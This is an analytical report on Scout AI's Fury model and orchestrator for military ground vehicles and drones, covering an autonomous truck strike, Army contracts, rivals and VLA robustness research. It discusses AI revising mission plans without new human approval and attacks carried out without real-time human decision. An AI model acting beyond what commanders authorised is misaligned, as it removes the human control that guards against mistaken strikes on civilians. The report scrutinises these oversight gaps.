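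Scout AI retrains its models at night, runs real and simulated missions in the morning and reviews the results in the afternoon, according to Foxglove, whose software Scout AI uses to monitor its robots. Former Army and special operations personnel run the missions five days a week at Forge, a training center near Paso Robles, California. They can give Fury instructions in words or mark points on a map, and the system records both along with the sensor data.

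A single night is too short to train a large model from scratch, so Scout AI is probably adjusting an existing one, which would fit Nominal's general description of VLA models as fine-tuned vision-language models. The short cycle also lets the company collect examples of a failure soon after it happens. But if most of the driving happens at one site, Fury may learn the hills around Paso Robles better than the forests or snow where an army might send it.

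In a February 2026 demonstration, a Fury model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission, and models with about 10 billion ran on the ground vehicle and drones, according to TechSpot, which cited a report in *WIRED*. Sacra, an investment research firm, gives the same sizes and says that the large model can run in a secure cloud or on a computer at the site. The figures are plausible, but they probably all come from Scout AI.

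It is also unclear whether the 10-billion-parameter models steered the vehicles. TechSpot describes them as agents that sent commands to the drive systems and flight-control AI already in the machines. If so, they may have chosen where each vehicle should go and left the driving to other software. But in April 2025, Scout AI said that Fury itself issued "real-time motor commands". Both descriptions could be accurate if the company uses different models for different jobs, which would also explain how some versions can run on a low-power chip.

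Scout AI has not named the pretrained model that Fury started from. Fury would inherit some of that model's strengths and weaknesses, and the company would have to follow its license. Scout AI also has not said whether Fury outputs tokens or continuous actions, or how many times a second it produces them.

The amount of training data is also unknown. Scout AI's *AI Infrastructure Engineer* job advertisement mentions building systems for "petabytes of multimodal data" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), but that indicates only how much data the company wants to handle. Scout AI also has not said how much of its training data comes from simulation.

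The most important information Scout AI has not published is Fury's test results, such as how far it drives between human interventions or how it performs on public datasets like RELLIS-3D. The company presumably has scores of its own, since its *AI Engineer* job advertisement lists experiments to measure Fury's performance in varied environments among the duties. When Scout AI announced its Series A, it called Fury "the most capable AI foundation model for war" but gave no measurements that would allow a comparison.

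## How does Fury direct several machines, and what did its February 2026 demonstration show?

A model that drives one vehicle can't divide a mission among several, so Scout AI pairs it with an orchestrator. The company first showed the orchestrator publicly on 18 February 2026, in a video of a ground vehicle and several drones finding a truck and blowing it up. If Scout AI's account is accurate, the system has carried out a strike from order to explosion at least once. But the company has published no success rate, and it has given two different descriptions of which decisions people made during the strike.

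The product's full name, the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, matches the name of software the US military had requested five weeks earlier. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, offered up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). It wanted software that could turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines.

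### From an order to a finished mission

According to Scout AI's February release, the commander enters a goal through the company's command-and-control interface, Fury drafts a plan, and the mission starts only after the commander approves it. The orchestrator then gives each machine its task in ordinary language.

While the machines work, the orchestrator collects their video and telemetry (measurements such as position, speed and battery level). It combines these with data from the command-and-control system into a live overview of the mission, which soldiers call a common operational picture. When the situation changes, it revises the plan and sends out new tasks. After a strike, it produces a battle damage assessment, an estimate of what the attack destroyed.

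People can read tasks given in ordinary language, and a commander can state a goal instead of a movement. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives the example of "find the red vehicle" in place of "move forward 10 meters". Such instructions can be ambiguous, however, because there may be two red vehicles.

Scout AI also said that the orchestrator "enforces" limits on timing, priorities, mission phases and "operational authorities", presumably meaning who may order what, but it did not say how. If the limits are only instructions to a language model, the model will probably follow them most of the time. Conventional code that blocks every command to act outside a permitted area is more dependable, as long as the code is correct and the vehicle's position is known accurately. A cautious design would have the model write the plan and conventional code check it.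 Scout AI contrasts Fury with systems that rely on "hand-engineered code and conditional logic", so it is unclear how much of this checking Fury includes.

### Commands for other makers' vehicles

A drone usually comes with a flight controller, software that keeps it level and flies it to a given point. Other programs can send it commands through an application programming interface (API), which defines the available commands and how to write them. Each manufacturer has its own API, so engineers normally write a separate translation program for every type of vehicle.

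Scout AI says its orchestrator does this translation itself, using the vehicle's documentation and "tool definitions", which list each command and the information it needs. The orchestrator writes the commands in JSON, a common text format that pairs names with values, such as "speed" with 5. The vehicle's own flight or driving software then carries them out.

JSON makes some mistakes easy to catch. A simple program can reject a command that lacks a speed or contains a word where the vehicle needs a number. A correctly formatted command with the wrong meaning is harder to catch. For example, one drone might measure altitude from its takeoff point and another from sea level. An altitude of 50 meters is sensible for the first drone, but if the second takes off from a hill 200 meters above sea level, the same number sends it to a point 150 meters underground. The orchestrator needs accurate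 documentation to account for this difference.

It is not entirely clear which part of Fury writes the JSON. According to Scout AI's release, the orchestrator both assigns tasks in natural language and generates JSON. According to TechSpot, the smaller models on the vehicles sent the commands. Most likely, the models pass tasks to each other in natural language, and JSON is used only at the last step, between a model and a vehicle. This would also fit Scout AI's website, which mentions "shared language protocols" as the way robots running Fury work together.

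### An invented example

The following mission is invented, and so is the command, since Scout AI has not published any real ones. An engineer wants to inspect a bridge 240 meters long, using a ground vehicle that carries two drones. Each drone can fly for 20 minutes. The engineer gives one order: "Photograph both sides of the bridge, and land each drone with at least five minutes of battery left." The orchestrator proposes this plan, and the engineer approves it:

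| Machine | Task | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | Park 600 m from the bridge, launch both drones and wait | None |
| Drone 1 | Photograph the upstream side and return | 2 + 8 + 2 = 12 minutes |
| Drone 2 | Photograph the downstream side and return | 2 + 8 + 2 = 12 minutes |

Once drone 1 reaches the bridge, its command might look like this:

```json
{
  "vehicle": "drone_1",
  "action": "photograph_route",
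  "route": "bridge_upstream_side",
  "speed_m_per_s": 0.5,
  "photo_interval_s": 2,
  "min_battery_minutes": 5
}
```

At this speed the drone takes a picture for every meter of the bridge and finishes its side in eight minutes.

Six minutes after takeoff, drone 2 reports an overheating motor and turns back with half of its side done. The other half would take four minutes. Drone 1 could photograph the rest after finishing its own side, but by then it would have been in the air for 14 minutes. The two-minute flight back would leave it with four minutes of battery, which would break the engineer's rule.

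The orchestrator can solve this by sending the ground vehicle to the bridge after drone 2 has landed. Drone 1 could then finish the job and land there with almost six minutes of battery left, but the vehicle would block the road to the bridge, which the engineer never agreed to. The orchestrator could make the change and report it, or wait for permission. Scout AI has said that a commander approves the original plan and that Fury adjusts it later, but it has not said which adjustments need new approval. A poor choice at the bridge would hold up traffic, but in a strike, a revised plan could send an armed drone to a different target.

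Some people involved in the Pentagon's challenge would not give a language model this much freedom. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) reports that they told Bloomberg it would be critical to use generative AI only to translate orders and to keep humans firmly in the loop. They worry that language models make errors and invent things. New Atlas raised a similar worry about drones "fabricating plans detached from reality". A commander who reads the first plan carefully might catch such a fabrication, but loses that safeguard if later revisions take effect without approval.

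An orchestrator is meant to adapt to new information without stopping to ask for instructions, as Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) explained. Software that only translates commands would have to stop whenever a plan broke down, and there may be nobody to ask if an enemy is jamming the radio.

### When the radio link fails

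If jamming cuts off drone 1 while it is photographing the upstream side, it can't receive the new task and has to rely on instructions it received before takeoff. Those could sensibly be to finish the approved task, start nothing new and fly back to the ground vehicle. But if the ground vehicle has already left for the bridge, drone 1 will return to an empty parking spot. The orchestrator should therefore track which machines have received the latest plan, and keep the vehicle where it is until drone 1 confirms the new landing place.

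Under the Pentagon's guidance for its challenge, an orchestrator must work when connections come and go, and may eventually have to run without the cloud. The software must also show operators accurately which machines they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control", as Breaking Defense reported. If a screen keeps showing a drone at its last known position with no warning that contact has been lost, a commander may believe they can still call it back.

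Conditional orders are one way to prepare for a lost link. In one example from the guidance, vehicles must hold their position and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line. A machine can apply that rule by itself if it can recognize a threat.

A group of drones also has to keep working after losing any one member, which, as DroneDJ pointed out, requires each drone to have substantial computing power of its own. Fury's weak point may be the large model that plans the mission. If jamming cuts that model off from the vehicles, the smaller models might continue with their own tasks, but something else would have to revise the group's plan.

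Scout AI says the orchestrator can "work in degraded comms" and "deploy at the edge", meaning on computers in the field. Degraded communications could mean a slow or patchy link rather than no link. Scout AI has not said how long its vehicles can continue without a link, whether one of the smaller models can take over the planning, or whether an armed drone that loses contact would finish its attack or turn back. An enemy can defeat a drone that turns back by jamming its link, but if the drone carries on, the commander can't cancel the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

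### The strike on the truck

Scout AI filmed the demonstration in Central California with one ground vehicle and several drones. The target was an unarmed truck, according to TechSpot. After the commander approved the plan, the ground vehicle drove off-road to its assigned position and released the drones, all within minutes of the order. The drones searched for the truck, and when one identified it, the orchestrator redirected the others. A drone then flew into the truck and set off an explosive charge. According to NextGenDefense, another drone watched from above and produced the report afterward.

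NextGenDefense described several ground vehicles moving into hidden positions, while Scout AI and TechSpot mentioned only one. There was probably only one, since the company had no reason to understate the size of its fleet. NextGenDefense and New Atlas also described spoken orders, whereas TechSpot wrote that someone entered a command phrase. The difference matters a little because Breaking Defense considered voice control probably the hardest part of the Pentagon's challenge, and a system that understands typed orders might still misinterpret shouted ones.

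Scout AI said that the machines operated "without scripted control, CGI, or manual operating". If that is true, Fury did something harder than older demonstrations did. The Navy's SWARM event used about a dozen boats in very simple maneuvers, and its LOCUST event used choreographed maneuvers, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Drone light shows, which also look like cooperation, usually follow routes that programmers set in advance.

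A demonstration can be unscripted in this sense and still be carefully prepared. Scout AI could have chosen familiar ground, parked the truck where a drone would easily find it and rehearsed the mission many times, without programming any vehicle's route. The company has not said whether it did any of this.

None of these accounts identifies an observer from outside the company. NextGenDefense worked from company footage, New Atlas credited Scout AI as its source, and Flaherty largely repeated the release. TechSpot called the event a "closed military test" but named no soldier or official who attended. Its source, *WIRED*, had spoken to Adcock. An independent observer may well have been there, but the details of the strike come from the company's statements and a video it chose to publish.

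### What people decided

According to the February release, a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision" after the commander approved the plan. By April, Scout AI was describing a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission executed by AI agents".

The company almost certainly meant the same event. It said in February 2026 that it was showing the orchestrator publicly for the first time, so an earlier public strike of this kind is unlikely. However, it dated the strike to its first year, and February 2026 was about a year and a half after its founding.

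The two descriptions leave different decisions to people:

| Decision | February description | April description |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Commander | Commander |
| Approving the plan | Commander | Not mentioned |
| Identifying the truck as the target | A drone | AI agents |
| Starting the attack | Apparently Fury, while an operator supervised | AI agents |
| Canceling the attack | Not stated | Not mentioned |

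"Human in the loop" normally means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. A person who only watches, and can step in if something goes wrong, is usually called "on the loop". Scout AI's phrase "in the loop for supervision" blurs the two, and its release doesn't state whether the operator approved the explosion. It states only that Fury "autonomously sequences follow-on actions" once a drone has identified the target.

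TechSpot's account fits the weaker meaning. It reported that the drone received "computational clearance" to detonate and that the system completed the attack without human intervention in real time. An operator may still have been able to stop it, but how useful that ability is depends on the time available. If a drone flying at 15 meters per second begins its final approach 150 meters from the truck, the operator has ten seconds to notice a mistake and cancel the attack, and can cancel it only if the radio is working.

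Both of Scout AI's descriptions can be true if "fully autonomous" covers only the period after the commander approved the plan. The February version is more informative because it includes the approval. The value of that approval depends on what the plan contained, which Scout AI has not published. If the drones were to attack a particular truck at a known place, the commander chose the target. If they were to attack any truck they found in the area, the commander chose only a description, and the software decided what matched it. Whether either plan would satisfy the military's rules on human judgment is a separate legal question.

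As with Scout AI, accounts of other companies' demonstrations can emphasize the machines and leave out the most important human decision. On 8 January 2026 the Pentagon ran an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which a leader drone and three followers struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video said the leader would identify what to hit, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets.

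Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon group that co-runs the orchestrator challenge, set a higher standard when the challenge opened. He called the human "the ethical decision maker," who must always understand what the system is doing and why, according to the Defense Innovation Unit. An operator watching several video feeds might see what each drone is doing without knowing why Fury sent it.

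### The value of a filmed success

The demonstration is useful evidence that Scout AI's parts work together. A ground vehicle and drones, directed by one system, carried out a mission that destroyed a truck. Many robotics projects fail at this stage, when programs that work well alone have to exchange information outdoors.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence of how often Fury succeeds, because Scout AI chose what to publish and has not disclosed the number of attempts. If the system completed the mission only half the time, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The company would then very probably have a successful run to show, and viewers could not distinguish that video from one of a system that never failed. Establishing a success rate would take many recorded trials, including the failures.

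The demonstration also appears to have been an easy test of judgment, since none of the accounts mentions another vehicle that the drones had to rule out. If the truck was the only vehicle in the area, software that attacked the first vehicle it found would have passed. A harder test would have included a similar truck that the drones had to leave alone, or a person walking up to the target after the commander had approved the plan. The accounts also don't mention any jamming, or any drone breaking down and forcing Fury to reassign its work.

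Scout AI estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development before being ready for deployment, according to TechSpot. The Pentagon's challenge may eventually provide independent evidence about orchestrators in general, since it evaluates whether operators can assign tasks to many kinds of vehicle and keep track of them. On 19 November 2026 the Department of War said it would publish the results once the challenge was complete, as Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported.

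## What has the US military bought from Scout AI, and who competes with it?

The US military has paid Scout AI to develop and demonstrate prototypes. None of its known contracts is an order for equipment for regular service, though one could lead to such orders. That contract is part of the Army's Unmanned Systems (UxS) Autonomy program, in which Scout AI competes with Forterra and Overland AI, two other developers of self-driving systems for military vehicles.

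### The Army's UxS program

On 27 August 2025, the Army awarded the three companies agreements worth about $15.5 million in total (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). These were other transaction agreements (OTAs), flexible contracts that the Pentagon often uses to buy prototypes from companies new to defense. The Army did not announce how it divided the money, but an equal split would give each company about $5.2 million.

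The companies had to install their software on the Infantry Squad Vehicle (ISV), a light, open truck that carries nine soldiers, and deliver prototypes for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026. Overland AI expected a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division to test its trucks for six months, according to Breaking Defense's *Army taps three companies to take ISVs unmanned*. Collin Otis, Scout AI's chief technology officer, said the Army was adding next-generation AI alongside older obstacle-avoidance systems, and that the new technology was much cheaper and more capable.

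Scout AI also said that the Army could buy up to $150 million worth of units after 16 months, ASDNews reported. That is almost ten times the combined value of the three prototype agreements, but the Army doesn't have to buy anything if the prototypes disappoint. The figure does not appear in the Army's notice, and Scout AI did not say whether it applied to Fury alone or to all three companies.

Textron Systems leads vehicle integration for Scout AI and works exclusively with the company on UxS. Another partner, Edge Case Research, handles the safety case. The Army had recently dropped a plan to give Textron a contract for a Robotic Combat Vehicle, which gave Textron a reason to look for new work in ground robots. The exclusivity seems to cover only UxS. According to Particle News, Textron also supplies the control software for a driverless supply vehicle from AM General, which uses autonomy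 from Carnegie Robotics.

In September 2025, within a month of the awards, the Army dropped the ISV from the UxS program and told the companies to choose their own vehicles, according to Breaking Defense's *Army shaking up new autonomy initiative, pivoting away from ISVs*. An Army spokesperson cited "the changing technology environment" and said the service would now judge how well the software performed a mission, not how it connected to other software. An industry official said that the ISV had deficiencies that made it a poor vehicle to automate, that there were safety risks, and that the contracts paid too little. The Army has not confirmed these reasons, but they are plausible. An average of $5.2 million is a small budget for adapting a crewed truck, making it safe and supporting months of trials.

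In December 2025 Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the service was evaluating other companies as well. According to Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts*, he promised the original three, among them Scout AI, "a fair shake across a bunch of tasks" but warned that the Army might end some ground-autonomy programs, including new ones.

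By August 2026 the Army had gone back to using a single vehicle and was testing only on the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle made by Polaris, which had supplied 12, according to Breaking Defense's *Army subbing Polaris MRZR unmanned trucks for ISVs*. Michael Rose, chief technology officer of the Army office that runs the program, said a shared vehicle would allow "a true head-to-head comparison". If each company brought its own vehicle, one company might do better because of its tires or suspension rather than its software. The change should suit Scout AI, which doesn't make vehicles, but it is unclear how much integration work the change leaves for Textron.

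All three companies said in August that they were still taking part. Rose would not say which companies' software the Army was testing on the MRZRs, or discuss future purchases or prices. No results seem to have come out since from the soldier trials planned for May 2026 or the comparison on the MRZRs. The original contracts run for 16 months, according to Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, so they should end in late December 2026 unless the Army has extended them.

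Scout AI could struggle in the comparison. A reporter who rode in one of its vehicles shortly before the planned trials found that the vehicle seemed comfortable on trails but wasn't ready to operate fully off-road, according to TechCrunch's *Coby Adcock’s Scout AI raises $100 million to train its models*. Rose has said off-road autonomy is the focus of UxS. But Scout AI had been training on military all-terrain vehicles for only six weeks at that point, so Fury may have improved a good deal by August.

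### The rest of the $11 million

Scout AI said in April 2026 that it had booked $11 million in military contracts. TechCrunch described these as technology development contracts with customers including the Army Applications Laboratory, which helps the Army work with commercial technology companies, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Scout AI joined DARPA's RACER program, which developed fast off-road vehicles, when the program was already under way.

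The company also won a place in the Army's xTechOverwatch competition. The Bush Combat Development Complex (2025), the Texas test site that hosted the final trials from 27 to 29 October 2025, reported that 640 companies applied. The Army selected 40 finalists, of which 37 attended and 20 won. Soldiers and other evaluators watched the machines work alongside armored platoons in tactical exercises.

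Scout AI was one of the 20 winners, with Fury running on a ground vehicle from Hendrick Motorsports. The win is better evidence than the company's own film of its February strike, because the Army set the tasks and judged the results. But it is still only modest evidence, because more than half of the competitors won and the published accounts give no scores or failure rates. The entries also ranged from ground robots to an automatic gun turret, so a win didn't mean that Fury drove better than another company's software.

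Each winner received $20,000 and the chance to compete for a prototype contract worth up to $2 million. These contracts last 18 months and require companies to build several prototypes and try them with an Army unit, according to *xTechOverwatch Open Topic* (2025). Scout AI probably won one of these contracts, because HigherGov's *Scout Ai* dates its most recent federal award to 19 January 2026, and the Army gave another winner, ModalAI, a contract for up to $1,999,798 that same month, according to HigherGov's *W5170126CA038*.

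Federal spending data are consistent with this. Scout AI has received two awards totaling $3,999,699, mostly or entirely from the Army, according to Sweetspot's *SCOUT AI INC*. The total is almost exactly twice the $2 million limit.

It also leaves about $7 million of the $11 million unexplained. The UxS agreement probably accounts for most of the gap. The National Advanced Mobility Consortium administers that program, as Army Recognition reported, and federal databases usually list such agreements under a consortium's manager instead of the company that does the work. If Scout AI received an equal share of the UxS money, its total would be about $9.2 million, leaving $1.8 million for DARPA and any other customers. According to TechSpot, chief executive Colby Adcock told reporters in February 2026 that the company held four Defense Department contracts, and this breakdown would fit that number.

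This reconstruction is rough, and the dates don't quite match. Scout AI said it booked the $11 million in its first year, which ended in summer 2025, months before the January award. Either the company counted loosely or its earlier contracts were larger than estimated here.

The xTechOverwatch work may be Scout AI's fastest route from prototype to real use. The Army's 1st Cavalry Division has been training with technology from Scout AI and 19 other companies at Fort Hood, Texas. TechCrunch reported that the division is expected to take the products that perform well on its next deployment, in 2027. If Fury is among them, it would be used in the field, but a division can deploy with a few prototypes without the Army ordering more.

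### Hendrick and the last tactical mile

The Army's next large purchase of ground robots may come from its Infantry Last Tactical Mile (ILTM) program. The robots would carry supplies to the front line and wounded soldiers back, across ground where a human driver would be in danger. John (2026), in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*, listed six companies the Army selected in August 2026: Maren-Go, Overland AI, Forterra, Hendrick, American Rheinmetall and HDT. An Army unit is due to evaluate their vehicles in early 2027, and the Army will use the unit's feedback to decide on production.

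Scout AI is not on the list, but Fury drives Hendrick's NOMAD vehicle. If Hendrick entered NOMAD with Fury, Scout AI would take part in the program indirectly.

There is no public confirmation that Hendrick entered NOMAD with Scout AI's software. The Army named neither Hendrick's vehicle nor its software, and reporters could not reach Hendrick on the day of the announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026). Hendrick could have entered a different vehicle, or NOMAD with another company's software. Scout AI would have had good reason to advertise a role in the program, so its apparent silence counts slightly against the idea.

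Even if Hendrick's entry does use Fury, the order so far is small. Each company will deliver four prototypes, or 24 in all.

### The rivals

Scout AI's competitors sell different combinations of software and machines:

| Company | What it sells | Examples of military purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Overland AI | Self-driving kits and its own vehicle, ULTRA | Prototypes for three Army efforts |
| Forterra | AutoDrive, a self-driving system, and vehicles built with partners | Self-driving system for a Marine Corps launcher in production; Army prototypes |
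| Shield AI | Hivemind autonomy software and drones | Hivemind for the Air Force's YFQ-44A tests |
| Anduril | Lattice command software, aircraft and other weapons | Army data network, worth up to $1.8 billion |
| Auterion | Software and small computers for other companies' drones | About 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine |

Overland AI is the competitor most similar to Scout AI. It came out of DARPA's RACER program and was testing its software with Army researchers in June 2024, when Scout AI barely existed, according to the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026). Besides its UxS and ILTM work, it has a $2 million contract to supply vehicles to the 1st Cavalry Division, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles*. Its kit competes directly with Fury, but unlike Scout AI, it can also sell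 the Army a finished vehicle, so it doesn't need a vehicle maker to choose its software first. FieldAI, another company from the RACER program, also won at xTechOverwatch.

Forterra is further ahead in sales. Its self-driving system, AutoDrive, is on ROGUE Fires, an uncrewed missile launcher that Oshkosh is producing for the Marine Corps. Scout AI hopes to make this kind of sale, in which its software runs on another company's vehicle and a military service pays for more than prototypes. Forterra also put AutoDrive on the Razorback, a ground vehicle from Hypercraft, in October 2026, according to *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (Ceder, 2026). But Carnegie Robotics beat Forterra in a contest to automate the Army's heavy supply trucks, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

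Shield AI has worked on military autonomy since 2015, two years before Anduril started, according to Fortune (2025). Its Hivemind software was designed mainly for aircraft, so it competes more with Scout AI's plans for Fury in the air than with Fury's work on the ground. Shield AI's size matters more than this overlap, since the $540 million in revenue it projected for 2026 is about 49 times everything Scout AI had booked by April.

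Anduril's most relevant product is Lattice, software that gathers data from sensors, vehicles and weapons and shares it across a force. In October 2026 Anduril won a five-year Army contract worth up to $1.8 billion to expand the Next Generation Command and Control network, which runs on Lattice, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*. The first period is worth $162.8 million, about 9% of the maximum, so the $1.8 billion figure needs the same caution as Scout AI's $150 million. Unlike Scout AI's, Anduril's money pays for extending the network to working units, beginning with I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific.

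The network's hardware overheated during a test in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. They were also using new drones that weren't yet connected to the network. Connecting such drones is close to what Scout AI offers.

Auterion, the software company from the Swarm Forge experiment, doesn't make its own drones. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay about $50 million for Auterion's Ukrainian kits, or roughly $1,500 each. Havoc is a less direct rival because it started with uncrewed boats. Adcock has spoken of using Fury at sea, but Scout AI's public demonstrations have involved only ground vehicles and drones.

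Primordial Labs, a smaller company, may be the closest competitor to Fury's orchestrator. Its product Anura lets soldiers direct robots in ordinary language so that each soldier can control more of them. American Rheinmetall chose Anura for an Army contract for self-driving supply vehicles, according to Grosswald's *American Rheinmetall Takes the US Army's Project Sustainment Award*. Scout AI expects its own version, Ox, to be its first widely adopted product. According to TechCrunch, Ox combines command software with rugged computers, radios and cameras, and lets one soldier give several machines an order such as "Go to this waypoint and watch for enemy forces."

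### The contest for drone-swarm software

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, which opened in January 2026, is a contest for this type of software. The Pentagon may award up to $100 million in prizes, but this is not an order for equipment.

The Pentagon has released little about who entered the challenge. DroneDJ reported that SpaceX and xAI had joined, and Google reportedly withdrew. Scout AI may also be taking part. Adcock said in February 2026 that the company was competing for a contract to control several drones as a swarm. The date and subject fit the challenge, but TechSpot's report of the remark did not name the competition.

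Winning would help Scout AI beyond the prize money, because the Pentagon would have compared Fury with other orchestrators on the same tasks. If Scout AI did enter, it faces companies with far more money and computing power. Its advantage would be experience with real vehicles, which the small UxS and xTechOverwatch contracts help pay for.

### Separate software or complete systems

Scout AI is betting that the military will buy the software that controls unmanned machines separately from the machines. Suppose an infantry battalion has supply vehicles from two manufacturers and drones from a third. If each company provides its own control software, soldiers have to learn three systems, and a drone that spots a blocked road may have no way to warn the supply vehicles. A single orchestrator directing all the machines could reroute the vehicles. If it also works without changing the machines'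 own software, as Scout AI says Fury's does, the Army can keep using the vehicles it already owns.

Software bought separately from the vehicle is also easier to replace. An army may keep a truck for decades, while AI models can go out of date within a year. If the truck maker also controls the software, the army has to wait for that company to improve it or buy a new truck. A separate contract lets the army hold a new competition for the software alone.

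Military purchases support this argument, at least for driving and flying. Oshkosh makes both the heavy trucks that Carnegie Robotics will automate and the Marine Corps launcher that uses Forterra's system. Anduril recently won the Air Force's contract for uncrewed combat aircraft (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*), but the Air Force chose Shield AI's Hivemind as mission software for Anduril's YFQ-44A during its development. If the military will buy software separately even for an Anduril aircraft, it could well do the same for a small supply vehicle.

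Miller's plans for the Army also leave room for a specialist like Scout AI. Miller said that some companies were very good at driving off-road, others at driving on roads, and others at functions that "you can layer and orchestrate", and that the Army wanted to match each company to the right job.

Makers of complete systems reply that joining the parts is the hard work. Pat Acox, a Forterra vice president, told Sanchez (2026), in *Forterra selected for Infantry Last Tactical Mile program*, that engineers can get a vehicle and a payload such as counter-drone equipment to exchange data within weeks, but that making them work as one system is "still measured in months of real testing". Forterra gains if buyers believe this, since it sells vehicles with the parts already combined, but some problems do appear only when the whole machine is tested. A jammer, for instance, can disable the navigation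 system and radios of the vehicle that carries it, and software that reads the vehicle's manual and writes correctly formatted commands would not discover this.

A single supplier is also easier to hold responsible. If a vehicle running Fury drives into a ditch, Scout AI might blame the brakes and the vehicle maker might blame Fury. The Army would have to pay someone to find the cause, or make one company responsible for both the vehicle and the software.

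The resupply program shows how common the combined approach is for smaller vehicles. American Rheinmetall will offer its Mission Master with its own software, and Overland AI will do the same with ULTRA. Forterra has teamed up with Polaris on MESA, which combines a Polaris utility vehicle with Forterra's AutoDrive. Because each of these competitors supplies its own software, an outside developer has little to sell. Price may limit the market further. For a separate robot program, the Army planned in 2025 to cap the cost at $650,000 per vehicle, and a software company and a vehicle maker would have to share whatever profit that left.

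Anduril poses a different threat to Scout AI's orchestrator. Its Lattice network already carries the data that an orchestrator needs, so Anduril could add mission planning and sell it to units that use the network. U.S. Army (2026) described a March contract that combines the service's purchases of Anduril's commercial products into one agreement, which should make it easier to add another product. When Anduril announced the $1.8 billion award, it said, "No single company should control every element of the Army's command-and-control stack." Companies often say such things when they own the layer that everyone else has to connect to, and the Army would do better to write open access into the contract than to rely on the promise.

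The Army still needs software to connect its robots to Lattice. When it changed UxS in September 2025, its spokesperson said the next challenge was to find the right software layer to connect autonomous vehicles to the new network. Ox could be that layer. The Army once tried to supply common software for its ground robots itself, the Robotic Technology Kernel, but Miller confirmed in December 2025 that the Army had abandoned it. Demand has grown since then, and in October 2026 the Army announced an autonomous warfare command and ordered the creation of autonomous units, according to Aviation Week's *Debrief*. Those units will need a way to direct machines from several manufacturers, whether from Scout AI, from a rival such as Primordial Labs or from Anduril.

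## How reliable are models of this kind, and how could Fury be tested?

Scout AI has published no test scores for Fury, and apparently neither has anyone else. The Army may have figures of its own, since it planned its soldier trials partly to assess how reliable commercial autonomy is, according to *Army selects three companies for UxS autonomy integration on infantry squad vehicles* (Taylor, 2025).

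Outsiders therefore have to rely on research into similar models. In that research, vision-language-action (VLA) models can do very well in familiar conditions and then fail after a modest change, though the newest models handle such changes considerably better. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robot arms, so it only partly applies to military vehicles.

### Robot arms in rearranged kitchens

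LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Its training data contain 50 human demonstrations of each task, all in almost the same layout. By 2025 many models completed more than 95% of the tasks. But the test scenes were nearly identical to the training scenes, so a model could pass by repeating a movement without locating the bowl.

*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) measured how well a program could control a robot arm by copying alone. The program found demonstrations that resembled the current scene and replayed their actions. It succeeded 91.7% of the time, although the researchers had not trained it to control the arm.

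*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one feature of the scenes at a time and measured how much the success rate fell. It later turned seven kinds of change into a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. The table gives some results from the first tests, as percentages of tasks completed. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA.

| Model | Original scenes | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
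|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT seemed to cope well with new wording because it often ignored its instructions. When the researchers gave it a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task anyway.

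*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness with different changes. OpenVLA and π0 scored above 90% on the original tasks and 0% once the objects had moved. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. In one trial, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood.

The camera results matter most for Fury, which has to run on many makers' vehicles with a single camera. A camera on the roof of a truck has a very different view from one on a low buggy. In Fei and colleagues' tests, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with one external camera completed 16.8% of tasks after the camera moved, compared with 59.7% for a version that also had a camera on the robot arm's wrist.

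Fury's performance probably wouldn't fall this much. Outdoor driving varies much more than 50 demonstrations of one task on one table, so a driving model would have little success replaying a fixed movement. But a model could still ignore instructions when selecting targets. If every training mission ended at a truck, a drone might learn to head for trucks regardless of its orders. Testers could check for this by leaving the truck in place and ordering the drone to find something else.

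### Results from late 2026

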